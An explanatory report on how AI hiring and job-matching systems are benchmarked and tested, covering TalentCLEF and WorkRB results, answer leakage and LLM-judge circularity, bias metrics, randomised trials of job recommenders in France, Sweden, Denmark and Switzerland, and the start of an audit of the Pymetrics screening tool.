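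A job title alone reveals very little about a person, so the organisers could publish real ones. It is also weak evidence of whether someone can do the job. The best team reached an average MAP of 0.534 across English, Spanish and German, compared with 0.360 for the baseline. Some of the strongest systems had about 500 million parameters and beat others with 7 billion.

A second task, ranking skills for a job title, again showed how many correct answers a test can miss. In 2025, the 125 job titles in the test had an average of 102 relevant skills each. For 2026, the organisers kept the same titles but expanded and revised the list of skills, partly by using a language model as a judge, and the average rose to 184.

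### 2026: synthetic résumés

For the second edition, described in *TalentCLEF at CLEF2026*, Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2026) wanted systems to read whole vacancies and résumés, because job titles and lists of skills leave out much of the context. They could not publish real résumés, so they made synthetic ones.

The organisers started with an internal database of real résumés and vacancies and measured which skills tend to appear with which jobs. People checked these statistics for possible leaks of private information. The organisers then used them to guide the writing of the benchmark's résumés and vacancies, which they chose to cover a wide range of industries, occupations, genders and ethnicities. TalentCLEF's *Description of the Corpus* adds that the documents were first written in English, and that people reviewed them for quality and consistency. Human experts then decided, yes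 or no, whether each résumé was suitable for a given vacancy. A language model translated everything into Spanish, and people checked the translations.

The finished test has 40 vacancies and 476 résumés in each language, plus 10 vacancies and 472 résumés for practice. There is no training set.

According to the lab plan, the data carries no privacy risks. This is probably close to true for documents built from statistics that people have checked, but without differential privacy, the method cannot support a claim of zero risk.

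Some of the same researchers used a more direct method for *JobResQA* (2026), which tests whether language models can answer a recruiter's questions about a résumé and a vacancy. They collected real résumés and vacancies from public job boards, paired them by job title, removed identifying details and generated synthetic versions. The dataset has 105 pairs from 24 industries. Starting from individual résumés should keep more of the odd details of real careers than starting from statistics, but each synthetic résumé may then be based on a real person's, so privacy depends much more on how well the researchers removed the identifying details.

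### The 2026 results

A team called classum won in candidate ranking with a MAP of 0.714, against the baseline's 0.383. Its scores in English and Spanish were almost identical, and it still reached 0.704 when the vacancies were in English and the résumés in Spanish.

The lead is large enough to take seriously. QTPride came second with 0.663 and bipboopbipboop third with 0.653, which is too close to rank them with confidence. Each of the 40 vacancies counts for 1/40 of the score, so the two teams would have tied if QTPride's average precision had been 0.4 lower on a single vacancy in both languages.

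Gasco and colleagues also tested whether systems react to gender. They made pairs of records that differ only in gender-marked words, such as names and job titles, and compared the resulting rankings with a measure called rank-biased overlap, or RBO. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, and it gives more weight to differences near the top:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over depths d of p^(d − 1) × overlap(d)

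Overlap(d) is the share of the first d results that the two lists have in common, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the weights fall. When p is 0.9, the RBO is 0.90 if only the top two candidates swap places and 0.996 if only the tenth and eleventh do.

The best average overlap was 0.990, again from classum. If p were 0.9, swapping the top two candidates for one vacancy in ten and changing nothing else would give that score. This submission also scored 0.704 across languages, so it was accurate as well as stable, though it was not the one with the MAP of 0.714. Other good systems were less stable. QTPride's overlap was 0.884, and the lowest was 0.696. One team, DevoMatcher, masked demographic details, but its overlap of 0.909 was only the fifth best.

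Gasco and colleagues warn that a high overlap shows that a system is robust to these particular changes, not that it is fair. They note that none of the top systems' developers reported a specific method for reducing bias, and that the language models inside these systems may have biases the test does not measure. For example, the test does not examine how systems treat career breaks, part-time work or all-women's colleges.

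A system can easily get a perfect overlap without being useful, for example by returning the same list for every query. In 2025, the test changed the gender of the job titles used as queries. A team called Ixa translated every title into English, which removes most grammatical gender, and got an overlap of 1.000. Its MAP was only 0.181, half the baseline's.

Such tests can also miss a simple form of discrimination. Suppose a system takes five points off every résumé with a woman's name. If the test changes all the names from men's to women's at once, every candidate loses five points, the order stays the same and the overlap is 1. With a mixed group of applicants, the same system would push women down the list. A test can catch this only if it changes some of the résumés but not all of them.

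### Sending models to the data

Researchers can leave records where they are and send the models to them, instead of making the records safe to publish. In medicine, hospitals using a platform called MedPerf run other people's models on their own patients' data and share only the scores. In recruitment, Yang and colleagues came close to this when they tested five language models on a company's private records.

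WorkRB's support for private tasks already provides much of the necessary software. A public employment service could turn its past vacancies and applications into a task, publish the format and annotation guidelines, and invite developers to submit models. Its staff would run each model on a computer with no internet connection and publish the results. Outside developers could then have their models tested on data from real applicants, using the same test for every model.

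Running the model where the data is held could be especially valuable for testing bias, because the company would not have to pass sensitive data to an outside tester, which Article 4a of the AI Act prohibits. The company would still have to delete the data afterwards, so it could not run the same test every year on the same people.

Scores can leak information too. Suppose a developer submits a model, then submits a second version that moves one person to the bottom of every list. Moving a wrong answer down cannot lower average precision, so if the MAP falls, the developer knows that this person was a correct answer for at least one vacancy and had probably applied for a job there. Removing names from the résumés would not prevent this, because the model could identify the person by work history, such as a junior developer who left InnoSoft in August 2020. The service could reduce the risk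 by rounding its scores, limiting the number of submissions and inspecting the code.

Developers also take a risk, because a company that hands over its model has to trust the service not to copy it. The developers of the largest commercial language models generally do not hand over theirs at all, so such a test would best suit open models and smaller vendors. An employment service with enough customers could perhaps require the test as a condition of buying the software.

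## How can a shared benchmark mislead?

A flaw in a shared benchmark affects everyone who relies on it, rather than just one company and perhaps its customers, as with a private test. Outsiders can find several flaws in WorkRB and the WorkRB Challenge, partly because the organisers published enough detail.

### Which tasks count?

De Lange and colleagues average each model's scores over seven task groups, and in English the winner depends on one group. The table shows how far CurriculumMatch, which has the highest average, leads JobBERT-v2, which has the lowest:

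| Task group | CurriculumMatch's lead over JobBERT-v2 |
|---|---|
| Skill recommendation | +0.4 |
| Occupation recommendation | +0.9 |
| Similar items | −3.0 |
| Candidate recommendation | −4.7 |
| Job normalisation | −2.2 |
| Skill normalisation | +5.0 |
| Skill extraction | +19.8 |
| Average of all seven | +2.3 |
| Average without skill extraction | −0.6 |

Without skill extraction, CurriculumMatch's average falls from 44.1 to about 43.6 and JobBERT-v2's rises from 41.8 to about 44.2, which moves JobBERT-v2 from last of the three English models to first. Leaving out any other single group would keep CurriculumMatch in first place.

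Neither average is wrong, since a job board that extracts skills from advertisements and an agency that ranks freelancers need models for different tasks. But WorkRB lets users run any selection of tasks, so a vendor could try every selection and advertise whichever average puts its own model first.

A plain average also lets one large gap outweigh several small ones. A common alternative is the mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks. On the same English scores, with ties counting as half a win, CurriculumMatch has a win rate of 0.68, JobBERT-v2 0.57 and ConTeXT-match 0.25, which reverses the order of the last two under the plain average. The winner still depends on skill extraction, because without it JobBERT-v2 leads by 0.67 to 0.63.

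Adding tasks helps only if they provide new evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers support claims of record performance, argues that tasks in one benchmark often share data sources and design choices, so adding similar tasks does not make the ranking more reliable. In WorkRB, for example, the skill recommendation and occupation recommendation groups use the same ESCO links in opposite directions, and the three English models finish in the same order on both. The two groups together make up two sevenths of the total.

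Some rankings are much more stable. *MTEB-BR* (2026) compares 93 models on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese. Dropping four redundant tasks left about 98% of model pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.97), but three of the top ten changed. WorkRB's English table has only three models, all within 2.3 points of each other, so its order is easier to change.

### When the answers leak

Anyone could download the original, labeled versions of the test sets used in the WorkRB Challenge. TechWolf's published rules prohibited using the questions or answers from those versions, but dozens of submissions appear to have used them anyway.

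Veys and colleagues detected this because the top grade covered both the human annotators' original answers and skills that the LLM judge considered equivalent, such as "use CAD software" alongside "use CADD software". Only the human answers were public during the challenge, and a system developed without them would be unlikely to favor them over the equivalents.

The organisers therefore took each query and calculated how often a public answer ranked above an unpublished one, counting ties as half. This is the same calculation as AUC. Suppose that a query has two answers of each kind:

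| System | Ranks of public answers | Ranks of unpublished answers | Pairs with the public answer ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the answers | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Has copied the answers | 1, 2 | 3, 9 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The submissions fell into two groups, with no results in between. Median results in the lower group ranged from 0.48 to 0.63 across the four extraction test sets. The organisers attribute the slight excess over 0.5 to lenient judging, since the judge added some skills that were not quite as good as the human's. In the upper group, 57 submissions scored exactly 1 on all four sets. They ranked every public answer above every unpublished equivalent for hundreds of queries. A system that guessed would have less than a one in a million chance of doing this for even 20 queries with one answer of each kind.

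The evidence strongly suggests that even a very good system could not legitimately score 1. Within the lower group, better systems tended to score lower on this check, and the strongest of them reached only 0.56. The check also flagged almost exactly the same submissions on all four test sets, although the sets have different queries and annotators.

The organisers removed 61 of the 218 submissions (28%), which came from 15 of the 43 teams. Many of the removed entries had been near the top. Twelve of the 15 teams had other submissions that passed, so they stayed on the leaderboard with their best remaining score.

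The check is good at detecting wholesale copying, but it would probably miss a team that used the public answers for one query in ten, or one that also moved near-synonyms of those answers up the list. It will not work on these test sets again, because the organisers have since released all the graded labels so that others can reuse the test. Both kinds of answer are now public, and a developer who trains on them will rank both highly and score about 0.5.

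Answers can also leak without anyone breaking a rule. The answers in WorkRB's skill recommendation test come from ESCO's links between occupations and skills. According to Gasco and colleagues, the official training data for TalentCLEF's skill-ranking task lists representative skills for each ESCO occupation. A model trained on that data has therefore almost certainly been given many of the answers to WorkRB's test.

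*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place on two general language-model benchmarks, assuming that training on a task's test data improves the model only on that task. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks when models were ranked by a plain average and 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate. On the other, with 57 subjects and 22 models, it needed 16 and 44.5 subjects respectively.

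WorkRB uses a plain average and is much smaller. JobBERT-v2 would overtake CurriculumMatch in English if leaked answers raised its skill extraction score from 27.5 to 44. Ranking by win rate would not prevent this, because coming first in skill extraction would also be enough there. However, WorkRB has no live leaderboard, so developers have less to gain by cheating.

### Do LLM judges favour similar systems?

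Veys and colleagues call circularity the challenge's most consequential limitation. Language models produced nearly all the labels, and the leading systems also used language models to rank the skills, in several cases with instructions much like those given to the labeling models. A system that makes the same mistake as the labeling models earns points for it.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, measured a strong form of this effect in web search. They had eight rerankers from three families label search results as relevant or not, then used each one's labels to score all eight, plus plain BM25. Each reranker's labels tended to place that reranker first and closely related models next. For example, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each ranked itself first and the other second.

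The judges also underrated an unfamiliar approach. Models from the two older families sometimes ranked the third family, Rank1, barely above BM25. But by human labels on one test set, the smallest Rank1 model had a MAP of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for BM25.

The challenge had a milder form of this problem. No contestant graded its own work, but the main judge was a Qwen3 model, and the teams in second and ninth place used smaller Qwen3 models as rerankers. The second judge, from Google's Gemma family, could only lower Qwen3's grades, so it could not restore good answers that Qwen3 had rejected.

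The organisers reply that the human expert who checked a sample of the labels graded much as the judge did, despite sharing neither its training nor its instructions. That is reassuring about the labels as a whole but less so about the ranking, because the check did not test whether the judge's errors helped some systems more than others. The organisers also argue that uniform leniency leaves the order unchanged, but the worry is that the judge may be more lenient toward systems like itself.

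LLM judges do seem reliable when the differences between systems are large. Meng and colleagues also tested a GPT-4o judge. When they ranked systems by MAP, its labels produced nearly the same order as human labels, with a Kendall's tau between 0.85 and 0.95. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar findings for nDCG, though agreement was lower on individual topics. Circularity is therefore unlikely to explain the winner's lead of 0.217 over the best baseline, though it could easily explain a lead of 0.01 over another language model.

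Veys and colleagues say that fully separating the two would require a set of queries labelled entirely by humans and kept away from any judge. A smaller project could start with the results on which the top few systems disagree, since only those results can change how the systems rank.

### Points for ignoring the question

One participant gained 0.023 by giving a bonus to generally useful skills, such as working in a team, regardless of the query. The participant tested the bonus on queries not used to calculate it, so the gain did not come from memorising answers.

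Adding 0.023 to the tenth-place team's score would have moved that team to second on this leaderboard. The bonus might have raised its score by less, however, because most systems whose code the organisers read had trained on the same validation labels and had probably already learned some of the pattern.

The organisers consider the method legitimate but concede that part of the score measures how common each skill is. Whether that matters depends on the use. "Work in a team" may be a perfectly good tag for a single advertisement, but it doesn't help decide which of two jobs suits someone if both ask for it.

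Labels for matching people to jobs can have the same weakness: on EHR-Bench's platform records, a word-counting model did best without seeing the résumés.

A simple remedy is to publish the score of a list that stays the same for every query. Developers could then see how much their systems gain from using the query. The WorkRB paper's baselines include a random ranking but no fixed list.

### Differences too small to measure

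A test with few queries gives noisy scores. Silchenko, the challenge's winner, estimated that with the 286 validation queries, a true difference of about 0.015 between two systems would show up as statistically significant about 80% of the time. The 50 skill normalisation queries added noise of about 0.03 to their part of the score.

On the test leaderboard, the teams in places 6 to 11 finished within 0.003 of each other. The limit of 0.015 doesn't apply directly there, because the test set has 1,873 queries. If noise shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, as it usually does, the limit on the test set is roughly:

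0.015 × √(286 / 1,873) = 0.006

By this estimate, the winner's lead of 0.0135 over second place is probably real, while the order from sixth to eleventh is nearly arbitrary. Veys and colleagues agree that the middle of the table is "unresolved rather than ranked", and say they draw conclusions only from much larger gaps.

The prizes depended on small gaps. Under TechWolf's rules, fourth place would also earn €500 because the winner had registered as a student team, and fourth and fifth place were 0.0009 apart. Each team could also submit up to ten times and keep its best score, which favours teams that made many slightly different attempts.

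Noise on the validation set may matter more in the long run, because developers use that set to decide what works. For example, Silchenko dropped synthetic training queries and features based on ESCO's attributes because of effects that were each smaller than 0.015, so other researchers should not treat either result as a general finding. De Lange and colleagues built 95% confidence intervals into WorkRB's averages, but the main results table in their paper doesn't include them.

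### Who writes the test?

Companies that sell hiring and skills software do much of the work on these benchmarks. The WorkRB paper has 19 authors, ten of whom work for TechWolf, Avature or Malt. Malt supplied the candidate-ranking tasks, Avature's researchers built the MELO and MELS crosswalk tests, and TechWolf's researchers built the JobBERT models and ConTeXT-match. TalentCLEF depends even more on industry. Its 2026 overview has 11 authors, ten of whom work for Avature or TechWolf.

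The same people often have several roles. Jens-Joris Decorte of TechWolf helped develop ConTeXT-match, WorkRB and the challenge. RecSys in HR's *Organizers* also lists Decorte as one of five organisers of the workshop that hosted the challenge. The others include people from the job sites Indeed and Jobindex. RecSys in HR's *Program* lists Decorte and Veys, also of TechWolf, as chairs of the session on the results.

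This creates a conflict of interest even if everyone behaves well. *Unified Work Embeddings* (De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte, 2025) introduced both WorkBench, the six-task forerunner of WorkRB, and a TechWolf model that came first on it. The model scored 2.6 MAP points higher than the next-best specialised model, also from TechWolf, and 4.4 points higher than a general-purpose model 73 times its size.

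The researchers chose the kinds of text to train on based on the benchmark's tasks. For skill normalisation, they gave a language model three examples from the validation set and had it write 20 alternative names for every ESCO skill. Nothing in the paper suggests that the model was trained on the test answers. This practice is known as training on the test task, and Gordienko and colleagues distinguish it from leaking answers. The people who write a benchmark can do this before it is public, and any other developer can do it afterwards.

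It still makes sense to involve companies, because few universities have a large collection of freelancer profiles or know which mistakes annoy recruiters. Without Malt, the version of WorkRB in the paper would have no candidate-ranking tasks.

The results do not look rigged in TechWolf's favor. CurriculumMatch, the best English model in the WorkRB paper, comes from Edinburgh Napier University and beat both TechWolf models. In the challenge, 32 of the 39 accounts on the final leaderboard beat TechWolf's ConTeXT-match, and the company's own researchers reported that result.

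The strongest safeguard is that WorkRB's public data and code are open. Anyone can drop a task, change the averaging or copy the whole benchmark and run it independently. Outsiders can also propose tasks. Rival companies, universities and the World Association of Public Employment Services are all involved, which makes it harder for one vendor to skew the test in its own favor unnoticed.

These safeguards help people find a bias after it occurs, but they do less to prevent one. TechWolf hosts the code in its GitHub account and provides the contact address for collaborations. The WorkRB paper mentions guidelines for contributors but no independent body that chooses the tasks or decides how to average the scores. A panel without products to sell could make those choices before anyone sees the results. The benchmark could also label each task and model with the company that supplied it, and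 show how a company's models rank without that company's own tasks.

TechWolf asked every team in the challenge to share its training and inference code with Veys, and promised to keep it confidential. The code made it possible to analyze the winning methods. Even with the promise of confidentiality, a start-up that competes with TechWolf might prefer not to enter.

### Mostly English, mostly ESCO

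In five of WorkRB's seven task groups, models rank entries from ESCO. CurriculumMatch averages 44.4 in English on those five, compared with 39.6 for JobBERT-v2. On the two groups that do not use ESCO, similar items and candidate recommendation, JobBERT-v2 leads by 47.1 to 43.3. Skill extraction accounts for most of the ESCO gap, so these results do not prove that CurriculumMatch is better only on ESCO tasks. Still, the overall winner may not suit an American company that uses O*NET or its own list of skills.

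WorkRB's tests cover languages unevenly. De Lange and colleagues note on the WorkRB website that tasks built on ESCO are available in up to 28 languages, candidate matching in five, and one skill-similarity dataset only in English. Veys and colleagues acknowledge that their English-only results don't show whether the best systems would produce as little nonsense in other languages. TalentCLEF's 2026 skill-ranking task was also English-only.

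Even within English, an average score can hide poor results for some vacancies. Veys and colleagues point out that a system could return nonsense for advertisements written in a particular style and still score as well as one whose mistakes are spread evenly. They suggest rewording each query without changing its meaning and checking whether the results get worse. The existing labels would still apply to the reworded queries, so the test would need no new annotation.

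## Does a better test score mean better matches for job seekers?

A system could do well on even a flawless benchmark without helping anyone find work. Most tests of job recommendation use past clicks, applications or hires as the correct answers, so they measure how well a system predicts what people did without it. To learn whether the system changes what people do, researchers have to show its recommendations to a randomly chosen group of jobseekers and compare that group with the rest.

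### Predicting a hire and causing one

Suppose a test set contains 100 nurses who each found a new job. System A's top ten recommendations include the job the nurse took in 60 cases, so its recall@10 is 60%. Most of those jobs are at nearby hospitals whose vacancies nurses check anyway. System B's recall@10 is only 20%, because it recommends many clinics the nurses have never heard of. But the nurses found the jobs they took without either system, so A might do little more than save them some time. If B's lists led even a few nurses to apply to a clinic that suited them better, B would be more useful.

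The test also leaves out nurses who found nothing and probably needed the most help. Bied and colleagues' recall measure has the same gap.

Recommendations can also replace activity that would have happened anyway. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) report a trial on Sweden's largest job board. Recommendations raised daily clicks on the recommended vacancies by 44%, but clicks on other vacancies fell by 1% and total clicks rose by only 0.4%.

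### When everyone gets the same advice

A vacancy usually has room for one person, so a recommendation that is good for one jobseeker can be bad if thousands receive it, a problem researchers call congestion.

In a hypothetical market with ten jobseekers and ten vacancies, each jobseeker has a 50% chance of being suitable for vacancy 1 and a 40% chance for each of the others. Each jobseeker applies only to the job at the top of their list.

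| | Everyone sent to vacancy 1 | One person sent to each vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being suitable | 50% | 41% |
| Expected hires | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Expected rejections | 9.0 | 5.9 |

The first approach would score higher on a test that scores each person's list separately, even though it fills a quarter as many jobs. To address this, *ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) proposes adding a second goal to a recommender's training, to spread vacancies more evenly over jobseekers. It reports both congestion and nDCG, so an offline test can at least detect the problem if its designers look for it.

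*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a Danish trial that measured how online advice affected real jobseekers. The researchers added vacancy information and suggestions of other occupations to an online dashboard for unemployed people, and varied the share who received this advice from region to region. Where fewer than half received it, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5%. Where more people received it, the researchers found substantial harm to other recipients, because they were now competing for similar vacancies. A small pilot would have made the advice look much better than it was at full scale.

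Congestion can also distort a trial's results by hurting the control group. Suppose half of all jobseekers would normally find work within six months. With the programme, 52% of participants do, but they take some jobs from the control group, whose rate falls to 48%. The trial then shows a gain of four percentage points, although participants gained only two and the control group lost two. Gautier, Muller and colleagues, in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, found this kind of spillover in an older Danish programme for unemployed people. Their model implied that extending the programme widely would reduce welfare, while a standard cost-benefit analysis of the trial implied that it would increase welfare.

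### The French experiments

Bied and colleagues tried to work out what a recommender should aim for, and then tested several against that standard. In their model, people apply for a job only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort and the risk of rejection. A high chance that someone applies is therefore a sign that the job would be a large improvement for them. If a is the chance that a jobseeker applies and p is the chance of being hired after applying, the value of recommending the vacancy is proportional to:

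p × −ln(1 − a)

Three invented vacancies show how this differs from simpler rules:

| Vacancy | Chance of applying (a) | Chance of hire after applying (p) | Chance of both | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.0092 |
| B | 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 0.0139 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.0105 |

A system that predicts applications would rank A first, and one that ranks by the chance of success after applying would put C first. A system that predicts hires would rank B and C equally. The model ranks B higher because jobseekers like it more.

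Bied and colleagues started with two recommenders. One compares vacancies with the criteria that jobseekers gave the employment service, with two thirds of the weight on occupation and skills. The other, VADORE.0, is a neural network trained on past hires. Their rankings differ greatly. On average, the vacancy that VADORE.0 ranked first was 2,027th in the first recommender's ranking.

In March 2022 the researchers emailed 102,314 jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 opened a list of ten vacancies. The researchers chose at random whether each person's list came from stated preferences, from VADORE.0 or from one of three blends of the two, so differences between the groups' responses can be attributed to the vacancies. People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies chosen by stated preferences. VADORE.0 raised this by 0.46 percentage points and the best blend by 0.64. Both gains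 are statistically significant, but the difference between them is too small to show that blending works better than VADORE.0's hiring predictions alone.

The second experiment, in June 2023, had 30,973 participants and six recommenders. A new one, VADORE.2, predicts hires with the help of stated preferences and predicted applications. The researchers used the responses to estimate a and p for every recommended vacancy, and from these the welfare index (the value formula above, multiplied here by 10,000):

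| Recommender | Chance of applying | Chance of hire after applying | Welfare index | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | 0.25% | 0.43% | 0.323 | 24% |
| Predicted hiring (XGBoost, a simpler method) | 0.49% | 1.14% | 0.825 | 61% |
| Predicted hiring (VADORE.0) | 0.44% | 1.38% | 0.848 | 63% |
| VADORE.2 blended with stated preferences | 0.55% | 1.54% | 0.990 | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 0.68% | 1.36% | 1.116 | 83% |
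| VADORE.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 1.221 | 91% |
| Best ranking according to the model | 0.66% | 1.94% | 1.349 | 100% |

Stated preferences did worst by far. Predicted hiring did much better but still fell well short of VADORE.2, which seems to have done better because it had more information about what people wanted. The use of hires as the target probably doesn't explain the gap. When people apply to fewer than 1% of recommended vacancies, the welfare index is almost the same as the chance of applying and being hired, so a system that predicted that chance perfectly would be close to ideal.

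I trust the ranking in this table more than its numbers. The published hiring rates imply only about 30 hires from 309,730 recommendations, and apparently one in the stated-preferences group. The confidence interval for VADORE.2's index, 1.205 to 1.236, looks far too narrow for an estimate that depends on so few hires. The index is also partly circular, because the researchers estimated the chance of being hired from the recommenders' own scores. VADORE.2's score was the only significant predictor, so VADORE.2 was likely to come close to the optimum.

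Applications are firmer evidence because there were 1,752 of them. People who received VADORE.2's list applied to about twice as many vacancies as those who received the stated-preferences list. VADORE.0's advantage was not statistically significant.

The experiments had no control group without recommendations, so they cannot show whether any of the six systems helped people find work. The model also does not account for congestion, which occurs when too many people apply for the same jobs.

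### Past experience or measured skills?

In *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) did include a control group. They recruited 1,264 unemployed people in the Swiss canton of Zurich and tested them on 12 abilities and traits that O*NET also rates, such as reading comprehension, memorisation and tolerance of stress. All of them could search for vacancies on a website built for the study. The control group got no recommendations, while the other two groups each saw the ten closest occupations by a different measure.

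The experience-based measure is the distance between the O*NET ratings of a person's previous occupation and those of every other occupation. Half of this distance comes from the 12 tested items and half from nine broader groups of ratings. The profile-based measure replaces the previous occupation's ratings on the 12 items with the person's own test results. The other half still depends on the previous occupation, so the trial compared two partly similar lists.

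Over eight months, the control group spent an average of 5.64 months unemployed. The table shows how much each kind of recommendation changed this, in months, with standard errors in brackets:

| Group | People | Experience-based | Profile-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,264 | −0.16 (0.20) | −0.19 (0.20) |
| Poor match with previous job, under four years in it | 112 | −0.09 (0.62) | −1.42 (0.70) |
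| Good match, four years or more | 525 | −0.20 (0.31) | −0.05 (0.31) |
| Good match, under four years | 78 | +1.41 (0.76) | −0.01 (0.80) |
| Poor match, four years or more | 549 | −0.38 (0.30) | −0.13 (0.30) |

Neither average effect is statistically significant. Given its standard errors, the trial could reliably detect only average effects of about 0.56 months (10%) or more, so it does not rule out a useful benefit.

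The people who seem to have gained had held their previous job only briefly, and it had suited them badly. Profile-based advice cut their unemployment by about a quarter. This is plausible, since they had little experience to lose by changing occupation. But the result comes from 112 people split across three groups. To correct for testing four subgroups, Bächli and colleagues used a lenient standard that allows up to 20% of discoveries to be false. The effect meets that standard but would not meet the more usual 5%.

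If the finding is right, career-prediction tests like those on JobHop have a weakness. They would tend to favour the experience-based list because it always starts with the previous occupation, even though that list apparently had no effect for people in the wrong line of work.

### Do recommendations raise employment?

The largest trials suggest that better test scores do mean slightly better matches. The Swedish trial randomised 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. Its recommender learned only from clicks, suggesting jobs that people with similar click histories had viewed. Even so, Le Barbanchon and colleagues found that employment rose by about 0.65% among the people who saw recommendations. A system that only predicts behaviour can therefore help people find work.

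The researchers randomised vacancies as well as people, so they could also separate the reasons for the effect. Jobseekers were 2% more likely to end up working at a recommended workplace. The extra applications alone would have raised this chance by 3.1%, but they succeeded less often than the applications people would have sent anyway, which reduced the effect by about one percentage point. Congestion reduced it by only about 0.05 points. The estimates are still changing. Another abstract of the trial by Le Barbanchon and colleagues puts another main effect, on the chance that a recommended pair ends up working together, at 5% instead of 10%.

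Sweden's small congestion effect is consistent with Denmark's large one because the Swedish system recommended specific vacancies, which differed from person to person, while the Danish dashboard suggested whole occupations.

A French trial tested recommendations designed from the start to avoid congestion. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, emailed about 500,000 jobseekers links to firms that were likely to hire, and compared them with about 300,000 who received no email. They chose the recommendations to maximise total expected employment, taking into account that each extra application to a firm is less likely to succeed. The share of people finding short-term jobs rose by 1%.

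The effect was limited because few people followed the advice. About 7% applied to a recommended firm, only one percentage point more than would have done so without it. The targeting itself worked well, since applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to an average firm on the platform.

In the UK, Belot, Kircher and Muller suggested alternative occupations to long-term unemployed people in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*. The effects on finding a stable job and reaching an earnings threshold were positive, and significant among those who used the search tool at least once. But Behaghel and colleagues cite a French trial in which encouraging people to use a private website with tailored job-search tips had no effect on employment.

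### Do offline scores predict trial results?

No study appears to have compared the offline scores of a range of recommenders with their effects on employment. The closest evidence concerns applications.

Researchers at the job site Indeed ran three recommenders on live users for two weeks and calculated offline scores for the same models every day. Kazama (2019), in *Predicting Online Performance of Job Recommender Systems*, reports how two of them compared with the third:

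| Measure | Nearest-neighbour model | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Live application rate | +17% | +48% |
| Precision@10 | +9% | +90% |
| Recall@10 | −38% | +70% |
| nDCG@10 | −47% | +60% |
| MAP | −54% | +51% |

Every measure correctly ranked the embedding model higher. But the nearest-neighbour model, which raised applications by 17%, scored clearly worse on MAP and nDCG, the main scores in WorkRB and TalentCLEF. Precision@10 got the direction right in both comparisons, and Kazama recommends it. The slides also conclude that offline scores are reliable enough to reject a model that does significantly worse on them, but applying that rule to MAP would have meant rejecting the nearest-neighbour model. Two comparisons are too few to show how often this happens.

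A 2017 competition on the job network XING was more encouraging. Organisers tested the best offline entries on live users, and the model described in *Content-based Neighbor Models for Cold Start in Recommender Systems* (Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen, 2017) won both the offline and live stages. That result does not show whether the other entries ranked in the same order in both stages.

The French project also allows a partial comparison. In an offline test on 2019 data, the job a person actually took was among the top 100 recommendations about 5% of the time when they were based on stated preferences and 57.5% of the time when they came from the neural network. In the 2023 experiment, a retrained version of the network had a welfare index 2.6 times as high as stated preferences, and its lead in applications was not statistically significant. The offline test ranked the two systems correctly but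 greatly exaggerated the difference, probably because it measured exactly what the developers had trained the network to do.

### What a trial costs

Trials of employment need to be very large because the effects are small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, each group needs roughly this many people, where p is the share who would be employed anyway:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

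If p is 50%, a relative increase of 0.65%, like Sweden's, is 0.325 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 380,000 people per group. Most developers want to know whether a new recommender is better than the old one, and that difference is likely to be smaller. Detecting a difference half as large as Sweden's would take about 1.5 million people per group. Adjusting for people's earlier employment can reduce these numbers, but few organisations other than national employment services and the largest job sites could run such a trial.

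Smaller live tests have to rely on clicks and applications. Wu, Pang and Cai (2024) report that even Indeed, which has far more users than any researcher could recruit, uses these to track its recommendations. A job site can count applications the same day, but it often never learns who was hired.

Trials are also slow. Bied and colleagues published their 2023 experiment in March 2026, and by then developers were building recommenders around much newer language models. The results are also specific to the place and people studied. Unemployment in Zurich was about 3.4% during the Swiss trial, and only 14% of the people invited took part. Advice that works for them might not work in a region with few vacancies.

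Even a successful trial may miss part of what matters to jobseekers. An earlier paper from the French project, *Designing labor market recommender systems*, raises the possibility that people who follow recommendations designed to get them hired will accept worse working conditions. The Swiss researchers could see which occupation people entered but not what they were paid. All the trials described here tested job recommendations made to jobseekers, so they provide no direct evidence about software that ranks candidates for employers.

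Offline tests remain the only practical way to compare dozens of models or check a small change, and outsiders can repeat them when the data is public. It makes sense to use them to discard weak systems and run trials only on the few that remain. That depends on knowing which offline scores to trust. Researchers could learn this with little extra work if employment services that test several recommenders on real jobseekers also published each one's precision, recall, MAP and nDCG on the same past data. The second French experiment alone would have provided six systems to compare.

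## What do audits of deployed hiring tools show that public benchmarks cannot?

Audits of applicant-screening tools in use provide the evidence closest to real outcomes. An audit can examine who applied, whom the tool recommended and where the employer set the cut-off, none of which a public benchmark contains. Such audits are rare because they need either the vendor's cooperation or a way to test the product without it.

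### Four million applications, one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,197,168 applications that one company, Pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. About 3.4 million people submitted them between December 2018 and December 2022.

Pymetrics assesses applicants with 12 or 16 online games instead of résumés. The games are meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, Pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job, and on random profiles from its database for contrast. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and Pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5.

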